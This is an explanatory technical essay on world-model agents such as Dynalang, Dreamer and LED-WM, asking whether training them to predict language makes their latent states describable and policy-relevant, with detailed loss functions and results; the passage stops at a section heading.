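# Training World Models to Predict Language: Does It Make Their Latent States Describable, and Does the Policy Use What Is Described?

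## What a world-model agent is and what a description of its latent state can be right about

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an agent's own actions. An agent that has one can learn partly from predicted experience, which takes fewer resources than trial and error in a real environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. This definition includes video generators that never choose an action.

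A world-model agent compresses its observations into a latent state, a vector that can have thousands of numbers, and chooses its actions based on that vector. This makes the agent hard to supervise, because nobody can tell from the numbers what it expects to find in the next room. One proposal is to train the agent from the start to predict language alongside images and rewards, so that the same vector produces both sentences and actions. Lin, Du and colleagues (2024) built such an agent, Dynalang, in *Learning to Model the World With Language*.

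### How the agent works

Lin and colleagues tested Dynalang in HomeGrid, a simulated grid home with a kitchen, a dining room and a living room. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it. As it moves, it receives text one token (a word or a piece of a word) per time step. Suppose it receives the sentence "the bottle is in the living room" and, some steps later, the instruction "get the bottle". It gets a reward of 1 once it is holding the bottle. The bottle is out of view when the instruction arrives, so the current image doesn't show where to go, and the agent needs a memory, which is its latent state.

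At each time step, an encoder turns the current image and token into numbers that update the latent state, which is a vector. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the present one and the chosen action. Several decoder heads, which are output networks attached to the latent state, predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues, and these predictions can be compared with what happened during training. Two more networks also take the latent state as input. The critic estimates how much future reward the agent will collect, and the policy, or actor, chooses the action. Zhu defines a policy as a mapping from the history of interaction, together with the task, to a probability distribution over actions. A world-model agent's policy uses the latent state in place of that history.

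In the bottle case, the encoder stores the hint in the state, the transition model has to preserve it while the agent crosses the dining room, and the reward head should predict a 1 for picking up the bottle. If all that works, the critic assigns a higher value to states nearer the living room, and the policy learns to go there.

### The recurrent state-space model

Dynalang takes its architecture from Dreamer, a family of agents that share one design for the latent state, the recurrent state-space model. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced this design, which splits the state into a recurrent part *h*, which carries information forward, and a sampled part *z*, which can take different values. If the whole state evolves deterministically, the model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit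 its errors. If the whole state is randomly sampled, the model has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps.

The current version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, has three equations at its core. Here *x* is the observation and *a* the action:

- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder, or posterior: zₜ ∼ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
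- Dynamics predictor, or prior: ẑₜ ∼ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The posterior and the prior are distributions over the same variable, but only the posterior uses the new observation. When the agent is standing at the living-room door with the hint in memory, the prior might spread its probability over several corners where the bottle could be. Once the agent steps inside and receives the image, the posterior concentrates on one of them. The latent state that the policy reads is the pair (h, z).

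Training pulls the two distributions together. The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part, and it enters the training loss twice:

- Dynamics loss: max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]), with weight 1
- Representation loss: max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)]), with weight 0.1

The symbol sg is a stop-gradient, which passes a value forward unchanged but blocks training from adjusting whatever produced it. The dynamics loss moves the forecast towards the encoder's output, while the representation loss moves the encoder, ten times more weakly, towards codes that are easy to forecast. The floor of 1 switches both terms off when the gap is below 1. Without it, the model could learn a state that is trivial to predict because it holds no information about the input.

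Once trained, the prior can run without new observations. Sampling z from it, choosing an action, updating h and repeating produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of future latent states. The actor and critic learn from these rollouts. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), a study of several Dreamer variants, the losses that train the actor and critic on imagined data do not directly update the world model. The policy can therefore use only what the world model's own training has put into (h, z), and adding a prediction task to that training changes what (h, z) contains.

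A description of "the latent state" can also cover only one of its two parts. New observations enter through the sampled part z, while information from thirty steps earlier survives, if at all, through the recurrent part h. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) reports experiments on a Dreamer-style model that received a slowly varying signal mixed with a strong distractor. An output head with access to both parts could answer queries about the signal through h while the distractor still filled z. The head's answers were informative about z only when it had access to z alone.

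The state approximates what decision theorists call a belief, a probability distribution over the true state of the world given everything observed so far. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that an exact belief, with known dynamics and rewards, suffices both for predicting observations and for choosing the best actions. Learned states fall short of that, and Kim stresses that they can fall short more for some purposes than for others. A state may forecast images well but lose a distinction on which the right action depends, and a compact state that supports good control may have discarded details that a person would want named.

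### Adding language to the training

An auxiliary objective is an extra prediction task whose error also adjusts the shared representation. For language the general form is

L = L_main + λ L_language

where L_main is everything the agent would have trained on anyway (in Dreamer, the image, reward and continuation losses plus the two KL terms) and L_language is the error of a language head, the output module that turns a latent state into words. Usually that error is the negative log-probability that the head gives to the correct next word. The weight λ sets how much the words count.

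The formula's effect on the agent depends on where the gradient can flow, since the gradient is the signal that training uses to adjust a network's parameters. If φ denotes the parameters of the encoder and transition model, then under joint training φ receives the gradient ∂L_main/∂φ + λ ∂L_language/∂φ, and the agent's representation shifts to make the sentences easier to predict. A stop-gradient between the latent state and the language head removes the second term. The head still learns to predict sentences from the state, but the agent is the same as it would be without the head, and λ affects only how fast the head learns.

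Joint training does not guarantee a visible effect either. Lin and colleagues added such a loss to a comparison agent without a world model. A linear layer had to reconstruct the current image and text from the agent's hidden state, and the loss had a weight of 1 in the total. Performance did not change meaningfully.

A probe is a small decoder trained on a representation to test what it can recover. The representation is either already finished or protected from the probe's training by a stop-gradient. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) used a stop-gradient in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*. Their agents explored a simulated room while a separate network learned to answer questions such as "How many blue objects are there?" from the agent's internal state. No gradient from the answers reached the agent. *Reading the Room* (2026) trained a small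 Dreamer model for 100,000 steps on simple control tasks, froze it, and then fitted a probe for "confusion" to its states.

Probes need to be weak. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that researchers typically use linear probes, because a complex probe could do the interesting computation itself, and its success would then show nothing about the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing neural networks, adds that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the representation lacks the information being probed for.

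Li and colleagues also count a world model inside a network as emergent only when no simple function could recover the same content from the network's outputs. An agent jointly trained to output sentences about bottles will hold information about bottles, so recovering such sentences from it shows that the training succeeded. Recovering them is evidence about what prediction alone taught an agent if that agent never had to produce language.

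### Three ways for a description to be right

Suppose that at step 40 the language head turns the latent state into "the bottle is in the living room". The sentence has *world accuracy* if the bottle is there. It has *latent faithfulness* if the latent state represents the bottle as being there, even if the bottle is elsewhere. It has *action relevance* if the agent's choices depend on that content, so that the agent would have acted differently if its latent state had placed the bottle in the kitchen.

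These can easily differ in HomeGrid because its objects move. At every time step, each object jumps to a new position with probability 0.05, so the chance that a bottle stays put for twenty steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The environment can announce a move in text, but not while another sentence is under way, so an agent can be left with an outdated hint. Suppose the bottle is now in the kitchen, but the latent state still places it in the living room and the policy walks there. The decoded sentence "the bottle is in the living room" is then false of the home, faithful to the state and relevant to the action. An overseer would learn more from it about why the agent went the wrong way than from a sentence giving the bottle's true location.

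In the same situation, the head could also produce "the bottle is in the kitchen". That sentence is true, so a score against the facts counts it as a success, but the state it is supposed to describe has the bottle elsewhere. This can happen because the head has its own parameters and because HomeGrid's sentences come from templates filled in from the environment's true state. If bottles in the training data mostly ended up in the kitchen, the head can reduce its error by learning that pattern without using the agent's memory.

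Faithfulness is the hardest of these to score, because there are no correct labels for a latent vector to check a description against. One standard is whether the description agrees with other predictions made from the same state. Lin and colleagues gave Dynalang's world model a hint that some papers and a bottle were in the living room, then ran the model forward and decoded the images. The objects' positions varied across samples, but all were consistent with the hint. If the decoded images kept showing the bottle in the living room while the language head produced "kitchen", the head's descriptions of the state would be unreliable.

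An alternative standard is reconstruction, which accepts a sentence if a second network can recover the original vector from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this tests whether a sentence identifies a state, not whether it describes that state. A head that produced "the plates are clean" whenever the state placed the bottle in the living room, and only then, would pass perfectly, even though the sentence doesn't mention the bottle.

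A description of the latent state can be correct without being relevant to the agent's actions. Suppose the policy searches the kitchen, the dining room and the living room in that order on every "get" task. The latent state may hold the bottle's true position and the head may report it correctly, but the policy would take the same route wherever the bottle was. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which a representation has two parts, one containing a model of the world, and all later computation uses only the other. Dreamer's policy receives the whole of (h, z) as input, but it need not respond to every direction in that space.

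*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found evidence of this gap in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts between images no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer even though probes could recover little of the count. A probe's accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how much the model uses the information, and the only direct check is to intervene on the representation. *Reading the Room* did this by subtracting from the recurrent state h its component along the confusion direction v, giving h′ = h − (h · v)v, and then tracking how the probe's later readings changed. The equivalent for the bottle would be to alter the part of the state that encodes its room and see whether the agent walks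 somewhere else.

### Three views on how to get there

A latent state is describable if correct statements about its contents can be decoded from it as text. The question is whether training a world model to predict language makes its latent state describable, and whether the policy uses what the text describes. One view is that language belongs in the training from the start. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) found that agents that have to predict descriptions and explanations learn relational and causal structure that they otherwise tend to miss. A second view, represented by the work of Das and colleagues, is that engineers should decode a trained agent's state without changing the agent, so that the decoding cannot alter what it measures. A third view is that neither approach is enough if predictions can bypass the text. In *Textual Belief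 States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore make the latent state itself a piece of text and let later predictions use only that text and the chosen action, a constraint they call strict mediation.

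## How Dynalang learns to predict language, video and reward together

Lin and colleagues built Dynalang by adding text to Dreamer's world model, both as a second input beside the image and as a second target for the decoder to reconstruct. They kept Dreamer's method for training the policy.

### One image and one token per step

At each step, the agent receives one image and one token, or padding when there is no text. The seven-word hint "the bottle is in the living room" therefore takes at least seven steps to arrive, in an episode of HomeGrid that can last 100, and the agent keeps moving while it arrives. The environment repeats the current instruction every 20 steps, and a new instruction cuts off any unfinished sentence.

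The words need not match the picture that arrives with them. Lin and colleagues reason that the model has to predict the future from all its past inputs, so it doesn't matter when a word came in as long as the state has kept it. In the first version of their paper, they also tried feeding in a whole sentence per step, but the agent learned much more slowly, perhaps because a single vector for a sentence loses detail.

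The world model has three parts. Here x is the image, l the token, r the reward and c a flag for whether the episode continues:

- Sequence model: ẑₜ, hₜ = seq(zₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ∼ enc(xₜ, lₜ, hₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ, l̂ₜ, r̂ₜ, ĉₜ = dec(zₜ, hₜ)

Unlike Dreamer, Dynalang has an encoder that computes z from the image and the token together. This single code has to represent both, and the agent has no separate channel for text.

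### The six losses

Training minimises the sum of six terms at each time step:

- Image: ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖²
- Language: −log p(lₜ | zₜ, hₜ)
- Reward: cross-entropy between r̂ₜ and twohot(rₜ)
- Continue: binary cross-entropy between ĉₜ and cₜ
- Regulariser: 0.1 · max(1, KL[zₜ ‖ sg(ẑₜ)])
- Prediction: 0.5 · max(1, KL[sg(zₜ) ‖ ẑₜ])

The image loss is the squared difference between the decoded picture and the real one. The language loss is small when the decoder gives a high probability to the token that arrived. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The reward head classifies the reward into bins. Its "two-hot" target splits its weight between the two bins nearest to the true reward, which keeps very large rewards from producing very large gradients (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). The continue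 loss is an ordinary yes-or-no classification error.

Dynalang's regulariser and prediction loss are the same as Dreamer's representation and dynamics losses, respectively, except that the prediction loss has a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.

Lin and colleagues minimise the total loss jointly over all the world model's parameters, so an error in predicting one word can change both the encoder and the recurrent network. In HomeGrid they train on sequences of 256 steps, so an error late in an episode can also change how the network stores a hint from near the beginning.

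### What the language loss trains

The language loss compares the decoder's output with the token the agent has just received, which was also an input to the encoder. This target is never a sentence about what the agent believes, expects or intends. When "bottle" arrives at step 12, the decoder must produce "bottle" from the state at step 12. The loss therefore trains the state to hold the current word, as the image loss trains it to hold the current picture.

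Once the hint is over and only padding arrives, the correct output of the language head is padding, even if the state still holds the bottle's location. An overseer who decoded the state at that moment would usually get only padding.

The prediction loss trains the forecast ẑ to match a code that will contain the next word, so the sequence model learns indirectly which words are likely to follow. Lin and colleagues note that nothing else in the objective trains the model to predict the next token from the words before it. These predictions can still be used to probe the agent's memory. In one of their examples, the agent has seen plates on a counter at step 30. Given the prefix "the plates are in the", its model predicts "kitchen" as the most likely next token.

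The model's completion is a forecast of the environment's text. HomeGrid generates its hints from templates filled with the true state, so predicting the next word well requires a good guess about where the plates are. The completion is therefore a plausible stand-in for a report of the model's belief, provided that the model uses its memory and not just how often plates end up in kitchens.

The floor on the prediction loss may weaken this training. Suppose the model has read "the bottle is in the", the next word will name one of three rooms, and the forecast gives each a probability of one third. If the code stores the room once and nothing else on that step is uncertain, the gap between code and forecast when the word arrives is ln 3, or about 1.10. The loss stops falling when the gap reaches 1, which happens as soon as the forecast gives the right room a probability of about 37 per cent.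 Training would then do little to make the model remember the room. On most steps other things are uncertain too, which keeps the total gap above the floor, so training still encourages the model to remember. Lin and colleagues don't measure how much of a hint the model retains because of the language terms and how much because of the image and reward terms.

Whether the language head outputs words depends on how the text is encoded. In HomeGrid and LangRoom it does, because each token is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 marking the word's place in the vocabulary. In Messenger and the navigation task, where the agent must cope with synonyms, Lin and colleagues first passed the text through T5-small, a pretrained language model with 60 million parameters. There the head learns to reproduce T5's vector for each token, using a squared error instead of cross-entropy, and turning its output into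 words would take a further step.

### How the policy learns from the state

The policy learns inside the world model. The sequence model and the actor run forward together for 15 steps from every state computed in the current training batch, while the reward and continue heads make their predictions. The image and language decoders do not run, so the model produces no sentences during this training.

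From each imagined rollout the algorithm computes a return, an estimate of discounted future reward:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)V(zₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁], with R at the last step equal to V(z, h)

V is the critic's estimate, γ discounts later rewards, and c shrinks the return if the episode is likely to end. The parameter λ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic at the next state versus the rest of the rollout. If the imagined rollout includes picking up the bottle ten steps ahead and the world model predicts a reward of 1 for it, the formula carries that reward back to the present state.

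The critic learns to predict R. The actor minimises

−sg(Rₜ − V(zₜ, hₜ)) / max(1, S) · log π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − η · entropy,

which makes an action more likely when its return exceeded the critic's estimate. S tracks the spread of recent returns, so that large rewards don't swamp the entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions varied.

Only the six losses update the world model, so the policy influences what (h, z) contains only indirectly. The actor's choices determine which experiences enter the replay buffer, the store of past episodes on which the world model trains. If an agent rarely enters the kitchen, its world model will have little training data about kitchens.

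In some later Dreamer code, the critic can also help train the representation. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, which documents a widely used implementation, describes an actor that still starts from states cut off from the gradient, but it adds a critic loss on real past experience that can reach the representation. Hafner and colleagues give this loss a weight of 0.3. Dynalang's appendix does not include it, but if someone rebuilt Dynalang on the newer code, the critic's errors could also shape the latent state.

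### The design comparison

Lin and colleagues evaluated the agent in four simulated environments, training it from scratch in most cases. The results date from 2023 and 2024, and the tasks are small by late-2026 standards.

| Environment | Text the agent receives | What the language head reconstructs | Environment steps | Dynalang's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | Instructions and hints | Words | 50 million | 281 million |
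| Messenger | Game manuals | T5 vectors | 1, 25 and 50 million for stages 1 to 3 | 148 million |
| VLN-CE | Navigation instructions | T5 vectors | 30 million | 268 million |
| LangRoom | Questions and answers | Words | 45 million | 243 million |

They began by asking whether this way of adding language to Dreamer was better than others. The test was stage 1 of Messenger, a grid game in which a manual tells the agent which figure carries a message, which should receive it and which is an enemy. Six alternatives competed with Dynalang:

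- A language-conditioned policy, in which the world model handles images only and a small network passes a summary of the text straight to the policy.
- A sentence encoder that feeds the world model one sentence at a time.
- An adapter that turns each image into ten pseudo-words, which a frozen T5 model processes together with the text.
- Cross-attention, in which the image embedding picks out relevant parts of a manual that T5 has encoded.
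- The cross-attention design with T5 fine-tuned.
- Cross-attention in both directions, from image to text and from text to image.

Dynalang scored higher than all six, although it learned its token embeddings from scratch and four of the rivals started with a pretrained T5.

The language-conditioned policy is the comparison most relevant to describable states, because its world model contains no language. But it differs from Dynalang in two ways, because its world model neither receives text nor reconstructs it. The result supports putting language into the world model but doesn't show that the language loss helped. Lin and colleagues did not run a version of Dynalang with text as input and no language loss, which would have isolated the effect of that loss.

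### Hints, manuals and navigation

HomeGrid has 38 tasks of five types: finding, getting, putting away, moving and opening things. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each completed task and then receives a new task. Besides the instructions, the environment can supply three kinds of hint. The first describes where things are or will be ("there will be fruit in the kitchen later"). The second describes how things work, such as how to open a bin. Each bin opens by pedal, grasp or lift, the environment picks the right action anew in every episode, and a wrong attempt disables the bin temporarily or permanently. The third corrects the agent with "no, turn around" when it has moved further from its goal.

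The comparison agents, IMPALA and R2D2, are model-free, meaning they learn to act from reward without a world model. Over two training runs each, Dynalang scored higher with every kind of hint than with instructions alone. R2D2 used instructions and corrections, which correlate closely with reward, but got worse as the language became more varied. IMPALA hardly learned the tasks.

The gain from hints is good evidence that their content influences the agent's actions, because Dynalang's policy can access text only through the latent state. It is weaker evidence about why Dynalang and the other agents perform differently, because they also differ in size. In HomeGrid, Dynalang had 281 million parameters, R2D2 had 27 million and IMPALA had 10 million. Lin and colleagues tried larger versions of R2D2 and IMPALA and found no improvement, but the largest had 37 million parameters, about an eighth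 of Dynalang's size.

In Messenger the agent has to combine the manual with what it sees. If the manual describes the goal as a fleeing wizard, for example, the agent must find the wizard that is running away. The manuals use a vocabulary of 1,125 words and describe the same figure in several ways. Lin and colleagues compared Dynalang with IMPALA, R2D2 and EMMA, an agent built specifically for this game, again over two runs. Dynalang learned faster than all of them and was the only one to make any progress on stage 3, the hardest. Lin and colleagues state in the first version of the paper that these are scores on the training games, so they show that the agent can fit games whose rules it must read, but not whether it can read a new manual.

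VLN-CE (vision-and-language navigation in continuous environments) puts the agent in photorealistic scans of real homes, where it follows instructions such as "Exit the bedroom, go straight down the hallway". The agent moves forward 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time, and must choose to stop at the right place. The benchmark has 10,819 instructions across 61 scenes. The agent receives reward for getting closer to the goal, 1,000 for stopping correctly and a penalty of 10 for stopping elsewhere. Dynalang succeeded on clearly more of the training instructions over three runs than R2D2 did over two. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it fell short of the best systems of the time, many of which learned from expert demonstrations or had architectures made for navigation.

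### Answering questions in LangRoom

LangRoom is the only one of the four environments in which the agent speaks. Four objects are in the corners of a room, and their colours change after every question. The environment outputs a question, such as "what color is the ball?", and after a pause outputs the answer, "it is blue". The agent sees only part of the room, so it has to walk to the ball during the pause. Its reward is 1 for producing the right colour word at the same step as the environment, −0.1 for a wrong colour, and −0.01 for speaking at any other time.

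The agent learned to go and look, and then to answer correctly. Its words here are actions that the policy learned to choose through reward, and they don't come directly from the language head. With 15 words to choose from, the agent could learn this by trial and error, but it failed to learn when Lin and colleagues added dummy words to raise the vocabulary to 10,000.

They solved this with the world model's own expectations about text. The environment gives the true answer after every question, whatever the agent did, so the world model learns to predict "blue" from having seen a blue ball. Lin and colleagues added a term to the policy's training that penalises it for straying from those predictions:

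KL[π(lᵃᶜᵗₜ | hₜ, zₜ) ‖ sg(p(l̂ₜ₊₁ | ĥₜ₊₁, ẑₜ₊₁))]

Here lᵃᶜᵗ is the word the agent says, and p is the language head's distribution over the next word, decoded from a one-step-ahead forecast. With this term, the agent with a 10,000-word vocabulary did as well as the agent with a 15-word vocabulary. The stop-gradient keeps policy training from changing the world model's prediction to match the policy.

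This is the one experiment in which the language head influences the policy, and it does so only as a training target. It is also the paper's closest thing to a check on decoded words, because the model can usefully predict "blue" only if its state has kept the colour. But Lin and colleagues measured the agent's score, not how often the language head predicted the right colour or whether it did so when the agent had failed to look.

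### Training on text alone

A world model can also learn from text alone. To train one this way, Lin and colleagues set the image and action inputs to zero and turned off the image, reward and continue losses. This leaves something close to a language model that predicts in latent space. They then loaded the pretrained world model into a new agent with an untrained actor and critic, and continued training on Messenger's second stage.

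An agent that learned its word representations from scratch did poorly there, and much worse than one that started with T5's. Pretraining on a small set of Messenger manuals closed most of the gap. Pretraining on TinyStories, a set of two million simple stories (about 500 million tokens) written by a language model, made the agent outperform the version with T5. One reason may be that the model could learn sentence patterns before it had to learn the game.

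The pretrained model can also generate text by running the latent state forward and decoding a token at each step. Given 50 tokens of a story about a boy who had lost his belt, one sample continued with the question from the real story, "Why are you sad, Tom?". Another began "Howeny, I did, get". On their project page, Lin and colleagues describe the samples as surprisingly coherent but below the quality of modern language models. The latent state can evidently support runs of connected words, but the samples don't show whether the model would describe a room accurately, because there was no environment to check the stories against.

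### How much of the state the paper shows to be readable

The evidence that people can read Dynalang's latent state is a few example rollouts, chiefly the one with the papers and the bottle in the living room. In that example, the world model had received a task as well as the hint, and its reward predictions can be compared with the decoded images. In one sample, the images show the papers on the table, and the reward head predicts a reward of 1 for picking them up. In the other, the images show the bottle on the table, and the reward head predicts no reward.

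This check is meaningful because two decoders agree about the same imagined state and the samples differ according to the task. Lin and colleagues first presented it under the heading that language "updates model predictions in interpretable ways", and in the later version they call it qualitative. But in these examples, the images and predicted reward make the state interpretable and provide the evidence that the model understood the words. The only decoded text about a HomeGrid home is the completion "kitchen".

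HomeGrid would have made a fuller test easy, because the environment tracks where every object is. A script could stop the agent at random moments, feed in "the bottle is in the" and record which room the model predicted. Comparing the predictions with the true locations would measure world accuracy, and comparing them with images decoded from the same state would test latent faithfulness. Lin and colleagues did neither. They also did not train a version with a stop-gradient before the language head, which would show how much of the decodable information depends on joint training. Their experiments also leave open whether the policy might ignore something that the head can describe, since they never changed the state and watched the agent's behaviour.

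### LED-WM drops the decoder

Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang to convergence with its published code and settings. It won almost none of the Messenger games it had not trained on. They then built a successor, LED-WM (Language-aware Encoder for Dreamer World Model), which uses Dreamer's recurrent state but takes in language differently.

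Dynalang leaves the network to work out which words go with which figure on the grid. LED-WM has a mechanism for it. For each figure, the encoder computes at every step how well its movement lines up with the direction leading away from the agent. The value is 1 if the figure is fleeing directly and −1 if it is heading straight for the agent. The encoder turns this record, together with the figure's symbol, into a query and compares it with a key for each sentence in the manual. The weights are a softmax over the matches:

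eᵢ = Σⱼ γᵢⱼvⱼ, with γᵢ = softmax(qᵢ · K / √d)

Here q is the figure's query, K holds the keys of the sentences, d is the length of each key, and v is a vector representing the content of each sentence. The encoder can match a ferry that keeps approaching with "the ferry chasing you is an enemy". It places the resulting vector e at the ferry's position on the grid, and an image network processes the grid.

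The other change, removing Dreamer's reconstruction decoder, bears directly on whether the states can be described. Nguyen and Lee removed it because, they report, it made the policy generalise worse. LED-WM therefore has no image loss, no language loss and no head that outputs words. Its state learns from the reward and continue predictions and the two KL terms. To make up for the lost training signal, the model also predicts rewards and continuation several steps ahead. These losses require the state to keep what a sentence implies for winning the game, but not whether the manual called a figure a "researcher" or a "scholar".

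The win rates below are percentages on unseen Messenger games, and those for Dynalang and LED-WM cover five training runs. CRL (conceptual reinforcement learning) is a model-free method with a safeguard against assuming that a given figure always has the same role. With its curriculum, EMMA trains on easier stages first.

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED-WM | 100 | 51.6 | 35.0 |
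| CRL | 88 | 76 | 32 |
| EMMA, with curriculum | 88 | 95 | 22 |
| EMMA, without curriculum | 85 | 45 | 10 |
| Dynalang, retrained | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Nguyen and Lee attribute LED-WM's weak result on stage 2 to the training games, which all have one chasing, one fleeing and one stationary figure, while the test games have other combinations. LED-WM won 96.6 per cent of games on a version of stage 2 whose test games keep the training combination. In MESSENGER-WM, a related set of games built to test new combinations, it scored between 1.15 and 1.31, where a perfect game earns 1.5. EMMA-LWM, an earlier agent with a language-conditioned world model, scored at most 1.18 in any of the three settings, with the help of expert demonstrations.

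Dynalang's scores may be fractions, which would make them 3 or 4 per cent, but even those would be strangely low. In stage 1, three motionless figures stand two steps from the agent, so an agent that ignored the manual and walked to one at random should win about a third of its games. Nguyen and Lee suggest that Dynalang fails because nothing in it ties sentences to figures, but that alone wouldn't put its scores so far below chance. They don't report how their retrained copy did on the training games, where Lin and colleagues had found Dynalang strong, so a fault in the retraining remains a possible explanation.

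The decoder result is also less precise than it looks. Nguyen and Lee give no numbers for LED-WM with its decoder, and a Dreamer-style decoder reconstructs the whole observation, so removing it doesn't isolate the effect of predicting words. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that predicting everything the agent receives will also give the best policy. If reconstruction makes an agent worse in new situations, its designers have a reason to drop the output that would let people read its state.

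### Language as an input in later agents

Most of the work that followed has used language to tell agents what to do. *World Models* (2026), a survey, credits Dynalang with combining language understanding and future prediction in one objective. The survey presents LUMOS as an extension to real robots. In LUMOS, a policy learns to follow instructions inside the latent space of a world model trained on recorded data. Fewer than 1 per cent of the data needed language labels, which were added afterwards. *DreamFormer* (2026) trains a robot-arm policy with a Transformer world model and tests it on sequences of five instructed tasks. The trained policy gets its goal only from the instruction and acts without imagining futures.

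*Tiresias* (2026) includes a shared benchmark for world models that take language input, with 15 datasets from four domains and three styles of instruction. The Tiresias agent proposes several courses of action from an instruction, ranks them, and imagines the outcomes of selected ones as a visual check before acting. The benchmark scores planning and imagination, so an agent can do well without describing its own state in words.

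## The case for training language prediction into the agent

Dynalang's language head reproduces words that the agent has just read. Most of the evidence that a language objective can change an agent's representations and behavior comes from agents that have to produce words they have not received.

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) placed an early agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction, such as "striped", that fitted only one of them. The agent earned a reward of 1 for walking to that object and −1 for walking to the other. It read the instruction, and it also had an output for predicting the instruction's words from the image, using parameters shared with its vision and language networks. Trained on reward alone, the agent learned nothing in millions of episodes. The version that learned fastest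 combined word prediction with three other auxiliary objectives: predicting the next image, predicting rewards and retraining the value estimate on stored experience. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the effect of word prediction alone. Hermann and colleagues pointed out that the word output could also make a trained agent more interpretable, since it gives the words that best fit what the agent is looking at.

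### Explanations as a training target

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues isolated the effect of the words in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. Their agent enters a room with four objects that differ in colour, texture, position and either shape (in a 2D grid) or size (in a 3D room). It earns a reward for choosing the odd one out, the object with a unique value on one dimension. Values on the other dimensions come in pairs, so the agent has to compare all four objects to find the odd one. In the 3D room the agent often can't see all the objects at once and must compare them from memory.

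During training, the simulator describes an object when the agent is next to it, with a property explanation such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chooses an object, the simulator produces a reward explanation, which gives the reason for the outcome, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the choice was wrong, the explanation lists the features the object shares with others. A small recurrent network has to generate these sentences from the output of the agent's memory, which the policy also uses. The agent never receives the sentences as input.

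The loss in the 2D tasks was

L = L_policy + 0.5 L_value + L_image + 0.033 L_explanation − 0.01 · entropy

where L_explanation is the sum, over the words of the sentence, of the negative log-probability of the correct word. Lampinen and colleagues chose its weight so that the term was about as large as the reinforcement learning losses early in training. L_image is an image reconstruction loss, which they dropped in 3D.

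The table gives the percentage of correct choices at the end of training.

| Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3 | 61.9 |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7 | 29.5 |
| Learning to experiment, easy | 96.9 | 24.0 |
| Learning to experiment, hard | 90.5 | 24.6 |

Random choice among four objects gives 25 per cent, so in three of the four rows the agents without explanations learned almost nothing. In the 2D task they learned position fully and colour partly, and hardly learned shape or texture. Agents with explanations learned all four dimensions.

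The experimenting tasks are harder because only one dimension counts in each episode, and the agent has to find out which. It gets three practice trials and a wand that can change one object's colour, shape or texture per trial. To test colour, it recolours an object so that one object has a unique colour, picks that object and sees whether a reward follows. In the hard version, the objects start in matching pairs, so recolouring one makes its former partner unique and the agent has to pick the partner. The fourth trial has no wand and is worth ten times as much. During training, the explanations also told the agent which dimension counted. At test time, it found the dimension without being told.

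### Which part of the explanation helps

The controls rule out several simpler accounts of these gains, including the possibility that any structured prediction task would have steadied the training. Sentences that Lampinen and colleagues drew at random from all possible ones gave no benefit. Sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what the agent had just done slowed learning in the basic tasks and led to no learning in the experimenting tasks.

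The benefit of predicting explanations doesn't seem to come just from having more information to learn from. An image contains far more information than a sentence, yet agents did badly when they reconstructed images without predicting explanations, and well when they did the reverse. Practice in recognising the properties didn't replace the explanations either. Lampinen and colleagues spent half of some agents' training episodes on instructions such as "red", with a reward for picking the matching object, and those agents learned the odd-one-out task no better than agents without the practice. The error in predicting explanations also fell well before the agent mastered the task, which fits the idea that the sentences taught the agent something it could then use.

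In the control most relevant to Dynalang, Lampinen and colleagues gave the agent the explanations as input, which did not help. When the explanations were both input and target, the agent did worse than when they were only a target, presumably because it could copy the sentence without working out the structure of the task. Dynalang's language loss also uses text as both input and target. Lin and colleagues' model-free comparison agent fits the same pattern, since it gained nothing from reconstructing its current image and text. Lampinen and colleagues note that it might work better to give the agent each sentence one step after it has predicted it, but they didn't test this. Dynalang's prediction loss, which trains the forecast of the next step, is closer to that arrangement.

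The gains also depend on the task's difficulty. When only position and colour could matter, agents learned just as fast without explanations as with them.

### A preference that the reward did not teach

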